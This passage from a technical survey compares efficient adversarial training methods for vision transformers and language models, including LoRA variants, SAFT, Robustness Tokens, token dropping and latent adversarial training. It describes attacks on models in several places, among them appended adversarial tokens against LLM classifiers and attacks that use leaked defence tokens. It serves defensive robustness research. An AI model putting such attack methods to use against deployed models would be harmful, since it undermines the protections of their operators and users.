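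Scoring every weight of the language model Llama-3.2-1B would take a lot of computation, so I-Guard scored only the weights in the model's LoRA modules. It then trained 20 to 25 of the 224 modules and was more accurate on altered texts than adversarial training of all of them. On climate claims with phonetic changes, for example, its accuracy was 39.09%, compared with 31.93%. But the task has three possible answers, and a model can reach such accuracy by giving the same answer nearly every time. The F1 score, which is low when a model rarely predicts some of the classes, was only 20.83%. A model that always gave the same answer and was right 39% of the time would score about 19%, so the defended Llama had learned little of use on these texts.

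## Selecting weight matrices and adding small modules

Some methods select individual weight matrices instead of whole layers, though each matrix in ViT-B still has at least half a million weights. These methods usually freeze the original weights and train a small module, most often LoRA, beside each matrix. CAAT (criticality-aware adversarial training) tunes only the matrices where it finds many critical weights, while FullLoRA adds modules almost everywhere.

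### CAAT: counting critical weights in each matrix

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Training via Criticality-Aware Fine-Tuning*, identify the individual weights that contribute most to robustness and apply parameter-efficient tuning to matrices where the number of these weights exceeds a threshold. I-Guard also uses individual weights to choose larger units, but it unfreezes any module that contains at least one top-ranked weight. With a threshold, a few top-ranked weights are not enough to unfreeze millions of others.

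*Sensitivity-Aware Visual Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar rule for ordinary fine-tuning. It defines a weight's sensitivity as how much the loss would fall if only that weight were trained. Measuring this exactly would take a separate training run for every weight, so the paper estimates it as the fall in loss after a single step of gradient descent. This estimate is roughly proportional to the squared gradient. Four hundred training images were enough to compute the scores, which took 5.5 seconds for ViT-B on one GPU.

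He and colleagues select the highest-scoring weights up to a fixed budget and count how many fall in each matrix. If the count is at least the number of weights in a LoRA module for that matrix, they add the module. Otherwise they train the selected weights directly. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, the module has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights. They would therefore add a module to a matrix with 20,000 selected weights, but train only the selected weights in a matrix with 5,000. They prefer modules where the count allows because a few scattered weights may not be able to change a matrix enough.

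Any rule that counts critical weights favours large matrices. Suppose 5% of ViT-B's weights were critical and scattered at random. Each attention matrix would contain about 29,500 of them and each feed-forward matrix about 118,000. A fixed threshold of 50,000 would select every feed-forward matrix and no attention matrix, although the critical weights were equally dense in both. Setting each matrix's threshold to the number of weights in its LoRA module reduces this bias but does not remove it. At a rank of 32, an attention matrix is selected when 8.3% of its weights are critical, and a feed-forward matrix when 5.2% are.

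Li and colleagues report that robustness was 4.3% lower than with plain adversarial training when they tuned about 6% of the weights. They also report that CAAT beat other lightweight methods on three datasets while training fewer weights.

### FullLoRA: modules throughout the network

*FullLoRA* starts from a comparison between a normally trained ViT-B and an adversarially trained one. The two differ most in the layer normalization before each attention and feed-forward part. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers, divides by the standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each number by trained values. LoRA leaves these trained values frozen. FullLoRA therefore puts an extra normalization in front of each LoRA module, a combination called LNLoRA:

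$$h = Wx + BA\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *x*, and γ and *b* are the new trainable scale and offset. The scale cannot expand what the module can compute, because multiplying the inputs by γ has the same effect as multiplying the columns of A by γ. Any benefit must come from the normalization, the offset, or easier training. A drawback is that one can no longer merge the trained module into W, because the normalization depends on the input.

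FullLoRA also puts modules in two places that LoRA usually skips: the patch embedding at the start of the network and the classification head at the end, which turns the final token into a decision. The table separates the effects of these changes for ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

| Modules | Trainable weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in the blocks | 4.72 | 84.11 | 45.13 |
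| LoRA, plus classification head | 4.74 | 84.36 | 45.59 |
| LoRA, plus patch embedding | 4.74 | 84.21 | 45.67 |
| LoRA, plus both | 4.77 | 85.55 | 46.26 |
| LNLoRA in all these places | 4.85 | 87.12 | 46.94 |
| None (full training) | 85.15 | 82.83 | 48.26 |

FullLoRA beats LoRA by 1.8 points under AutoAttack. The two extra locations add only about 50,000 weights but account for 1.1 of those points, and the normalization accounts for the other 0.7. Wang and colleagues found less benefit from the normalization. LNLoRA beat LoRA by 0.4 points on ViT-B, matched it on Swin-B, and did slightly worse with the TRADES or MART loss.

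The 4.72 million weights of ordinary LoRA follow from the sizes of the matrices. A module of rank *r* for a *d*-by-*k* matrix has *r*(*d* + *k*) weights, and the rank here is 32. If the query, key and value matrices form one matrix of 768 by 2,304, one block needs:

- 32 × (768 + 2,304) = 98,304 weights for query, key and value
- 32 × (768 + 768) = 49,152 for the output matrix
- 2 × 32 × (768 + 3,072) = 245,760 for the two feed-forward matrices

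This makes 393,216 weights per block and 4,718,592 over 12 blocks. Separate modules for query, key and value would bring the total to 5.3 million. *FullLoRA* and Wang and colleagues both report 4.7 million, so they must have used the combined matrix. Query, key and value then share a single matrix A, so their changes all depend on the same 32 combinations of a token's numbers.

On ViT-B, FullLoRA lay between LoRA and full training on all five datasets. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent:

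| Dataset | LoRA | FullLoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.13 | 46.97 | 48.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53 | 25.80 | 27.49 |
| TinyImageNet | 18.42 | 20.80 | 22.07 |
| Imagenette | 60.00 | 64.02 | 67.60 |
| ImageNet | 42.32 | 45.17 | 47.39 |

Clean accuracy was 4.3 points higher than with full training on CIFAR-10 and about the same on the other datasets. FullLoRA's robust accuracy is 1.3 to 3.6 points lower than full training's, a relative loss of 2.7% to 6.1%. CAAT's relative loss is similar, at 4.3%, and it trains a similar share of the weights, so it is not clear that choosing matrices by count beats adding a module to nearly all of them.

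### AdvLoRA and DAC-LoRA for vision-language models

Vision-language models process images and text together, for instance to find the caption that matches a photograph. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied one such model, BLIP, on image and video retrieval. Attacks on the images reduced the performance of models adapted in the usual ways by about 31% on average.

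AdvLoRA, the method of Ji and colleagues, changes how the LoRA matrices start. Ordinary LoRA starts with matrices whose product is zero. AdvLoRA groups the columns of the original matrix W₀ into *r* clusters, then uses the cluster centres as one LoRA matrix and each column's distances from the centres as the other. It adjusts both matrices to bring their product close to W₀, then trains them on attacked images, multiplying their product by a trainable constant α. Ji and colleagues report that this is more robust than ordinary LoRA.

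The clustering may matter less than it seems. Keeping the *r* largest terms of W₀'s singular value decomposition gives the closest rank-*r* matrix to W₀. If the adjustment step gets near this optimum, the product will be nearly the same wherever it started. The new start also changes the layer's output before training begins, unless α starts at zero, because the product resembles W₀ and the layer adds it to W₀.

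DAC-LoRA changes the attack instead. Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only a few training images per class. The attack starts weak and grows stronger during training. To measure how much further an attack could go, DAC-LoRA uses the score

$$c(x) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

where x⁰ is the original image, *x* the attacked one and *g* the gradient of the loss at *x*. The score estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget. A pixel value that the attack has not moved contributes ε|*g*|, and one already at the limit in the harmful direction contributes nothing. DAC-LoRA stops each attack once the score falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold as training goes on. A low score does not always mean a strong attack, however. If the gradient vanishes, as in gradient masking, the score approaches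 zero even though the attack has failed.

The table compares LoRA trained on clean images, LoRA trained against a PGD attack of fixed strength, and DAC-LoRA. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD, in percent, for a CLIP model built on ViT-B:

| Training | Caltech101 (objects) | DTD (textures) | Oxford Pets | UCF101 (human actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.16 / 29.19 | 63.73 / 6.68 | 80.99 / 10.08 | 80.44 / 4.00 |
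| Fixed PGD | 82.60 / 61.01 | 37.59 / 19.50 | 4.80 / 3.24 | 1.14 / 1.14 |
| DAC-LoRA | 94.20 / 72.86 | 55.20 / 31.44 | 81.98 / 44.45 | 71.85 / 37.75 |

With a fixed attack, training collapsed on two datasets, leaving accuracy little better than guessing. Weakening the early attacks prevented this, much as it had helped Mo and colleagues train ConViT-S. The absolute robustness figures deserve caution because Umrajkar tested only against PGD. The attack was probably also mild, since the model trained on clean images still classified 29% of the attacked Caltech101 images correctly.

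### Are robust updates sparse rather than low-rank?

Ji and colleagues argue that adversarial adaptation is inherently low-rank. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the useful changes are sparse rather than low-rank. Their evidence is that SAFT, which trains scattered single weights, beat LoRA and two of its variants. The table gives their results for ViT-B, in percent:

| Method | Trainable weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet PGD-20 |
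|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.7 | 79.51 | 41.58 | 38.63 | 55.53 | 6.71 |
| LNLoRA | 4.8 | 79.59 | 41.79 | 39.07 | 56.03 | 7.92 |
| DoRA | 4.8 | 80.16 | 43.18 | 40.29 | – | – |
| SAFT | 3.1 | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 | 54.40 | 18.01 |
| Full training | 85.2 | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 | 58.82 | 18.64 |

SAFT led by about three points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11 points under PGD-20 on TinyImageNet, where LoRA and LNLoRA had little robustness. Even with a mask of 1%, or about 0.6 million weights, SAFT was more robust than any LoRA variant under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

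Wang and colleagues use DoRA to argue that the low-rank limit causes the gap. DoRA separates the size of each column of a matrix from its direction:

$$W' = m \odot \frac{W_0 + BA}{\|W_0 + BA\|_{\mathrm{col}}}$$

DoRA divides each column of W₀ + BA by its length and multiplies it by a trainable number from the list *m*. *ChainDoRA* (2026) explains that the idea came from comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which change magnitudes and directions differently. DoRA adds one trainable number per column to LoRA, as *MAP* (2025) notes, or fewer than 0.1 million for all of ViT-B.

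Wang and colleagues say that DoRA still trails SAFT because BA has a rank of at most 32. But DoRA's total change can have a higher rank, because rescaling the columns of W₀ by different amounts can by itself produce a full-rank change. DoRA closed more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT under AutoAttack. This is consistent with the low-rank limit doing some harm, but the comparison cannot show that the limit causes the rest of the gap.

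The learning rate could explain much of the result on TinyImageNet. In *FullLoRA*, the rate for LoRA was 5, which is 125 times the 0.04 that Wang and colleagues state. LoRA also starts slowly because B is zero at first, which leaves A with no gradient. A larger constant α/*r* in front of the product BA could make up for a low learning rate. The first changes to the layer grow with the square of this constant, so it would have to be about 11 times as large to offset the 125-fold difference.

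The table compares how far LoRA fell short of full training in the two papers. Both used ViT-B and a rank of 32, and each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for full training and then for LoRA:

| Dataset | *FullLoRA* | Shortfall | Wang and colleagues | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26 → 45.13 | 3.13 | 41.16 → 38.63 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49 → 22.53 | 4.96 | 22.58 → 19.76 | 2.82 |
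| TinyImageNet | 22.07 → 18.42 | 3.65 | 14.92 → 4.89 | 10.03 |

A rank of 32 therefore does not by itself make LoRA collapse on TinyImageNet. The learning rate is a likely cause, but the images also differed in size (224 pixels across in *FullLoRA* and 64 in Wang and colleagues' experiments). Another reason for doubt is that LoRA collapsed under one training procedure in DAC-LoRA and worked under another.

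On the two CIFAR datasets, by contrast, LoRA fell further short at the high learning rate than at the low one, so tuning the rate may not remove its disadvantage there. SAFT came closer to full training, but the fully trained model it was compared with was weak. The LoRA model in *FullLoRA* was 3.5 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than the SAFT model.

A higher rank seems to help only a little. In *FullLoRA*, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.10% with modules of rank 8 to 45.82% at rank 16, 46.94% at 32 and 47.12% at 64. If the low rank were the main obstacle, the last doubling would probably have added more than 0.2 points, unless the useful changes need a far higher rank. The rank may still have put LoRA at a disadvantage on ViT-S. Modules of rank 32 in all of that network's block matrices would hold about 2.4 million weights, but Wang and colleagues list 1.1 million, so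 they probably used about half the stated rank or left some matrices out.

Weight placement is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference between SAFT and LoRA. Both train only matrices inside the blocks, but SAFT can concentrate its trainable weights where the adversarial gradients are largest, while LoRA gives every matrix the same rank. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (Li, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies and found that the best place to tune depends on the task. Methods that update only outlying parts, such as BitFit, gave a much better trade-off than average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while tuning the attention layers worked better on more complex datasets. A fairer comparison with SAFT would use a LoRA model whose ranks are distributed according to SAFT's score.

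One could also test directly whether robust updates are sparse rather than low-rank, by measuring how full adversarial training changes each matrix. For each change, one would compare the share of its sum of squares held by the largest 5% of entries with the share captured by the best rank-32 approximation. Even in a 768-by-768 matrix of random, normally distributed numbers, these shares are about 28% and 15%. The first share would have to be well above 28% for the change to count as sparse, and the second well above 15% for it to count as low-rank. The change might be both, for example if it affects only a few rows. For now, the evidence favours SAFT over LoRA under one training recipe, but it does not establish that robust updates are sparse rather than low-rank.

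### Elytra: LoRA modules as security patches

A LoRA module can stay separate from the network, so one can add it later without changing the original weights. In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) use such modules as security patches, like those software companies issue for newly discovered vulnerabilities. They took two transformers that classify traffic signs and trained a LoRA module of rank 16 against each of five attacks: a one-step attack, PGD, AutoAttack, and two that cover part of the sign with a square or round sticker.

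They combined the five modules in two ways. One was to train each module separately and merge them all with weights that add up to one. The other was to train them in sequence, so that each new module learns with the earlier ones already in place. The table gives results for ViT-B, in percent:

| Modules in use | Clean | PGD | Square sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74 | 75.14 | 89.14 | 73.65 |
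| AutoAttack module | 98.99 | 98.51 | 93.57 | 97.92 |
| Square-sticker module | 98.98 | 75.84 | 98.45 | 75.38 |
| All five, merged | 59.30 | 53.09 | 52.31 | 53.97 |
| All five, in sequence | 99.42 | 98.82 | 98.70 | 98.37 |

A single module worked well against the attack it was trained on but did not always help against others. Merging two modules usually worked, but merging all five made the network far worse than using no modules. Neddo and colleagues attribute this to interference between the modules. Training in sequence avoided the problem, and reversing the order made almost no difference.

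These accuracies do not show that the patched network would withstand a new attack. Neddo and colleagues made the training attacks against the unpatched network and did not update them while training the module. They cite Danskin's theorem to justify this, but it applies only to perturbations that are worst for the current weights. The attacks also seem weak. Without any module, the network still classified 73.65% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, whereas the normally trained networks in *FullLoRA* scored zero. A proper test would run AutoAttack against the patched network.

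It is also unclear how freely one could remove a patch. If there is only one module, removing it restores the original network exactly. But when modules are added in sequence, each learns to work with the earlier ones, so removing an early module might disrupt the later ones. Neddo and colleagues tested only adding modules. Removable patches also don't strictly require LoRA, since one could undo a SAFT update by keeping a list of the changed weights and their old values.

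## Selecting tokens in images and prompts

In a transformer, "selecting tokens" can mean three quite different operations, whether the tokens are patches of an image or pieces of a text:

- **Adding tokens.** The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the values of a few extra tokens.
- **Dropping tokens.** Training skips unimportant image patches to save computation, but still updates every weight.
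- **Limiting a defence to certain tokens.** A small trained module corrects the hidden states of some tokens in a prompt. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token.

### Robustness Tokens: training a few added tokens

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, defend DiNOv2, a public vision transformer that turns images into features for other tasks. Anyone can download DiNOv2 and design attacks against it, so a classifier built on its features inherits its weaknesses. They train ten extra tokens, keep them secret and append them to the tokens of every image. In the base-sized model each token has 768 numbers, so training adjusts 7,680 values, about 0.009% of the model's size.

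The added tokens should leave the features of clean images unchanged and restore those of attacked images. Let f(x) be the original features of image *x*, *r* the added tokens and x^adv an attacked version of the image. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\big(f([r, x]),\, f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r, x^{\mathrm{adv}}]),\, f(x)\big)\right]$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The attack is a 30-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 that pushes the features away from their clean values. It needs no labels, so the same tokens can serve several tasks. Training took about 200 steps of eight images each.

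The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent, without the tokens before each arrow and with them after it:

| DiNOv2 size | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 31.9 | 0.5 → 29.5 |
| Base | 83.4 → 83.1 | 0.0 → 50.0 | 0.9 → 46.4 |
| Large | 85.5 → 84.2 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 1.8 → 60.1 |
| Giant | 85.2 → 85.6 | 0.3 → 63.1 | – |

Even one token helped a lot, and using more than ten brought little or no further gain. The extra tokens also add little computation. A 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches has 256 tokens, so ten more make the sequence about 4% longer.

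Pulfer and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit massive activations, a few values inside large transformers that are far bigger than the rest. In the DINOv2 example they plotted, the attack shrank these values and the tokens brought them back to normal. In another model, OpenCLIP, the tokens seemed to make them larger than normal, yet the features still recovered well, so restoring the massive activations probably doesn't fully explain how the tokens work.

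All the attacks in the table targeted DiNOv2 without the added tokens. They are transferred attacks, because the tokens are part of the defended model and the attacker does not know them. Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box attacks because the attacker knows the model's weights and training data. The results show only that the tokens help when the attacker does not know them.

### What if the attacker learns the tokens?

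Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens, since training is quick, but reply that the attacker would have to guess how many tokens the defender uses and in which layers. An approximate guess may be enough, though, because every set of tokens learns to restore the same features. One could test this by training two sets from different random starting values, creating adversarial images against the model that uses one set, and trying those images on the model that uses the other.

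A related experiment suggests that the defence would fail if the tokens leaked. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) studied prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen transformer to a new task by training added tokens. Existing defences looked robust when the attack ignored the added tokens, but robust accuracy fell to about 1% when the attack took them into account. The paper did not test Robustness Tokens, which are also trained only on attacks that ignore the tokens.

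The earlier attacks failed because they used the gradients of the model without the tokens. Eskandar and colleagues attribute the false robustness to gradient masking, but their own attack succeeded using the gradients of the complete model, so those gradients were useful.

Their method, ADAPT, attacks the complete model throughout training:

$$\mathcal{L} = L\big(f(\theta_p, x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(\theta_p, x'_p),\, y\big)$$

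Here θ_p are the added tokens and x′_p is an attack on the model with its current tokens. ADAPT puts tokens into every layer, which worked much better than adding them only at the input, even with the same number of trained values. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that tokens at the input leave a fragile feature extractor unchanged. They also train the patch embedding and the classification head.

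ADAPT reached about 40% robust accuracy while tuning about 1% of the parameters, roughly a hundred times the share trained in Robustness Tokens. Added tokens can therefore provide some robustness without being kept secret, but they probably need more than a few thousand trained values to do so. They save storage when one model serves many tasks, but Eskandar and colleagues note that they save no time in training or use, since every input still passes through the whole network.

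The attacker's knowledge also matters for text prompts. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) found that how well both attacks and defences work on models like CLIP depends on the text prompt. Its method trains a more robust prompt and leaves the model's weights frozen.

### Dropping patches during training

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, instead dropped tokens to make training faster. For *p* tokens of width *d*, one transformer block needs about

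$$12pd^2 + 2p^2d$$

multiplications. The right-hand term comes from comparing every token with every other and grows with the square of *p*. But ViT-B has a width of 768 and cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, so this term makes up only about 4% of the total. The cost is therefore nearly proportional to the number of patches, and processing 40% fewer saves about 40% of the computation.

Attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT) drops the image patches that have the least influence on the others. In each block, it averages the attention weights over the heads, then adds up the weights each token receives from all tokens. Suppose three tokens attend to tokens A, B and C with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The totals are 1.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, so AGAT would drop C first. It drops 10% of the remaining tokens in every block of ViT-B, which leaves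 about 61 of the 196 patches for the last block. The dropped patches were mostly background.

Wu and colleagues compared AGAT with fast adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack, and with dropping 40% of the patches at random before the first block. The table gives results for ViT-B on ImageNet, with accuracy in percent:

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy (trained at 2/255) | PGD-100 at 2/255 | PGD-100 at 4/255 |
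|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 86 | 70.31 | 50.06 | 33.39 |
| Random dropping | 55 | 65.80 | 36.81 | 30.01 |
| AGAT | 56 | 70.41 | 51.11 | 34.78 |

AGAT was about as robust as fast adversarial training and took 65% as long. Its lead of about one point may be noise, because another table in the same paper lists 49.26% instead of 50.06% for the same baseline. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because AGAT uses the full model at test time and its accuracy stayed above 50% in separate tests against three other gradient-based attacks and the gradient-free Square Attack.

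The large gap between AGAT and random dropping may not come only from the attention score, because the two methods also drop patches at different points. Random dropping removes patches before the network processes them, so the training attack gets no gradient for those pixels and cannot use them. AGAT removes a token only after the block's attention has mixed that token's information into the others, so the attack can still use every patch. Dropping a random 10% of tokens in every block would show how much the score contributes.

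AGAT still updates all 86 million weights of ViT-B. It reduces the cost of each step, but does nothing to limit which weights change.

### Later ways to train on fewer tokens

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, use fewer tokens only in the early part of training. Their method, AdvXL, starts with a long period of adversarial training on fewer tokens with a one-step attack. A short period with full-size images and a three-step attack follows. They compared three ways to cut the 196 tokens of ViT-B to 49, and the table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent after both periods:

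| Tokens in the early period | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 196 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 49 at random | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| 49 in one block | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| 49 from a smaller copy of the image | 73.0 | 52.5 |

Shrinking the image worked best, perhaps because it keeps some information from every part of the picture. It also requires no score. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test attention-guided dropping, so it is unclear whether AGAT's rule would do better with so few tokens.

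Each reduction cuts the computation of the early period to a quarter. The later period adds about 60% as much computation as the shortened early one, so AdvXL uses roughly 35% as much computation in total as the version with all the tokens. The later period is necessary because robust accuracy with the small images was only 39.3% without it.

Using these savings, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on more than a billion images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. They estimate that the same training with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Most of the improvement came from the larger model and dataset, which the savings made practical. Like AGAT, AdvXL updates every weight of the image model.

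*MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases adversarial pre-training on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image.

Other methods drop tokens during inference, which creates a new weakness. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) describes attacks that aim to increase the computation these models do rather than cause wrong answers. AGAT and AdvXL avoid this problem because they reduce tokens only during training.

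### Latent adversarial training for language models

Searching for adversarial texts is slow because tokens, unlike pixel values, cannot change slightly. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states at one layer instead, since these are continuous. It trains the model to give the right answer both with and without the worst perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{H} \in \mathcal{B}(H_l(x),\, \epsilon)} \ell(f_\theta(x; \tilde{H}), y)\right]$$

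Here H_l(x) are the hidden states of text *x* at layer *l*, and H̃ are perturbed hidden states within distance ε of them. A real attacker can usually change only the text, so LAT relies on these perturbations resembling the effects of adversarial texts.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, made LAT cheaper for language models that classify texts, for example as spam. They freeze the model and train one small module, using a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). The module changes the hidden state *h* of a token to

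$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix R picks out *r* directions in the hidden state h, and the module replaces the values along them with Wh + b. For example, if h = (5, 2), R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 1, the module replaces the 5 with 2 + 1 = 3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. If an attack had disturbed only the 5, the module could use the 2 to correct it.

He, Lin and colleagues use 64 directions and apply the same module to each of the last 20 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the module has about 524,000 trainable values, or 0.0066% of the model. Applying the module to more tokens does not increase this number.

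Their other change makes the attack cheaper. Before training, they score every neuron in the feed-forward parts by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and summing the absolute values over a set of clean texts. Like I-Guard's product of weight and gradient, this estimates how much switching off the neuron would change the loss. They remove the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores, and the smaller model that remains, the surrogate, stands in for the full one during the attack. A training step then works as follows:

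1. Run eight PGD steps on the surrogate to find a damaging perturbation for the hidden states of the last 20 tokens.
2. Apply the perturbation to the full model and compute its loss.
3. Add the loss on the unaltered text.
4. Update only the module.

### Which tokens and which layer?

He, Lin and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack makes the model misclassify. They used two attacks that append ten tokens to a text. One chooses the tokens using gradients, and the other tries random tokens.

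Pythia-1.4B, a smaller language model, classified film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The gradient-guided attack succeeded 61% of the time when the module corrected only the last token, and 26% when it corrected the last 20 tokens. The model's clean accuracy did not change.

Correcting only the last token, even perfectly, is not enough. The classifier bases its prediction on that token, but the next layer's attention mixes in information from the nine other attacked tokens. He, Lin and colleagues also prove that the influence of these tokens stays limited if the module restores every token in the window to nearly its clean state. The theorem assumes that the module can do this and does not show that training achieves it.

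In the experiment, the window also determined which tokens the training attack could perturb. The model with a one-token window therefore trained against a narrower attack, which could explain part of the difference. Perturbing 20 tokens during training while correcting only the last would separate the two effects.

Placing the module in an early or middle layer worked much better than placing it in a late one. He, Lin and colleagues suggest that by then the perturbation has spread through too many layers for a small correction to remove it. A wide window is also useless at the last layer, because there is no later attention step where the other tokens could affect the answer.

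The module also needs enough directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient-guided attack succeeded 94% of the time with 4 directions, 87% with 16, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. The rate was still falling steeply at 64, so a larger module might be more robust. In *FullLoRA*, raising the rank of the modules from 8 to 64 added only about two points of robust accuracy, perhaps because there were modules throughout the network.

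### How much can one prune the surrogate?

Removing 25% of the surrogate's neurons raised the attack success rate on Pythia only from 26% to 33%. Removing 50% raised it to 89%, close to the 97% for an undefended model. A heavily pruned surrogate produces perturbations that no longer harm the full model, so training on them does little to make it more robust.

The choice of neurons was just as important. When He, Lin and colleagues removed a random 25%, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Pruning by their score tended to keep neurons in early and middle layers. On spam detection, pruning 25% lowered the success rate from 26% to 8%. All these rates come from 100 texts, so the seven-point increase on film reviews could be chance, but the difference between scored and random pruning is far too large to be.

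### What the savings cost in robustness

The table compares the method, which combines the module with the surrogate, with LAT on all weights. It gives attack success rates on film reviews, with LAT before each arrow and the cheaper method after it:

| Model | Trainable share | Fewer operations per step | Gradient-guided attack | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0066% | 16% | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.05 |
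| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0085% | 41% | 0.10 → 0.26 | 0.06 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0203% | 31% | 0.14 → 0.33 | 0.01 → 0.14 |

The number of operations fell by 29.6% on average. This is a better measure of the compute needed for training than the tiny share of trainable weights, because the attack has to run most of the model no matter how few weights are trained. However, the model also became easier to attack in every case. On Llama, the gradient-guided attack succeeded on 15% of texts instead of 2%, compared with 97% without a defence.

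The average saving is hard to interpret. The 16% saving on Llama is what the formula from He, Lin and colleagues gives for a surrogate with no neurons removed. Pruning 25% of the neurons should have saved about 29%. Part of the 41% saving on Qwen comes from perturbing a later layer than LAT did (18 instead of 8), which shortens the path that gradients travel back. If both methods perturbed the same layer, the saving would be about 33%.

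On other tasks, the method that needs less compute was sometimes more robust than LAT. With Pythia, the gradient-guided attack succeeded on 8% of spam-detection texts under this method and 29% under LAT. On a password-matching task, the rates were 52% and 88%. He, Lin and colleagues describe tuning LAT's layer and perturbation size for film reviews but not for these tasks, so LAT might do better with other settings.

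The gradient-guided attack took the trained module into account, which makes this a fairer test than the one for Robustness Tokens. The window at the end of the text also gave some protection against tokens added near the end of a review but before its final words. These succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 58% without a defence. Tokens added at the start succeeded about a quarter of the time with or without the defence. He, Lin and colleagues did not test attacks that used more computation or were designed around the window's position, and their experiments cover only classifiers, not models that write free text.

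## What is saved: weights, memory, time and energy

SAFT, CLAT and SAFER each train only a small part of a network at a time, but a training step takes about as long as in full adversarial training because most of the computation is spent generating adversarial examples. Selective methods can save memory, but the saving is proportionally much smaller than the reduction in trainable weights.

### Counting the computation in one step

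If one forward pass is one unit of computation, a backward pass takes about two, because it computes two kinds of gradient. Gradients with respect to each layer's input carry the error signal back towards the image, and gradients with respect to each layer's weights are used to update those weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three units.

An attack step changes only the image, so it needs the forward pass and the input gradients but no weight gradients. This takes about two units of compute. Ten attack steps and one update take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, only one of which is for weight gradients. Skipping every weight gradient would therefore save at most 1/23 of the compute, or about 4%.

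This way of counting comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also measured the operations with software. They got 27 units for a ten-step attack with the TRADES loss, which runs the update on both the clean and the attacked image. The table applies the same reasoning to other cases:

| Training | Attack (units) | Update (units) | Total | Share spent on weight gradients |
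|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| One attack step | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| Seven attack steps | 14 | 3 | 17 | 6% |
| Ten attack steps | 20 | 3 | 23 | 4% |
| Ten attack steps, TRADES | 21 | 6 | 27 | 7% |
| Twenty attack steps | 40 | 3 | 43 | 2% |

The count assumes that matrix multiplications and convolutions account for nearly all the work, and that the attack code computes no weight gradients. Computing these unused gradients at every attack step raises the total for ten steps from 23 units to 33. Freezing weights would then seem to save up to a third of the computation, but fixing the code could give full training most of that saving.

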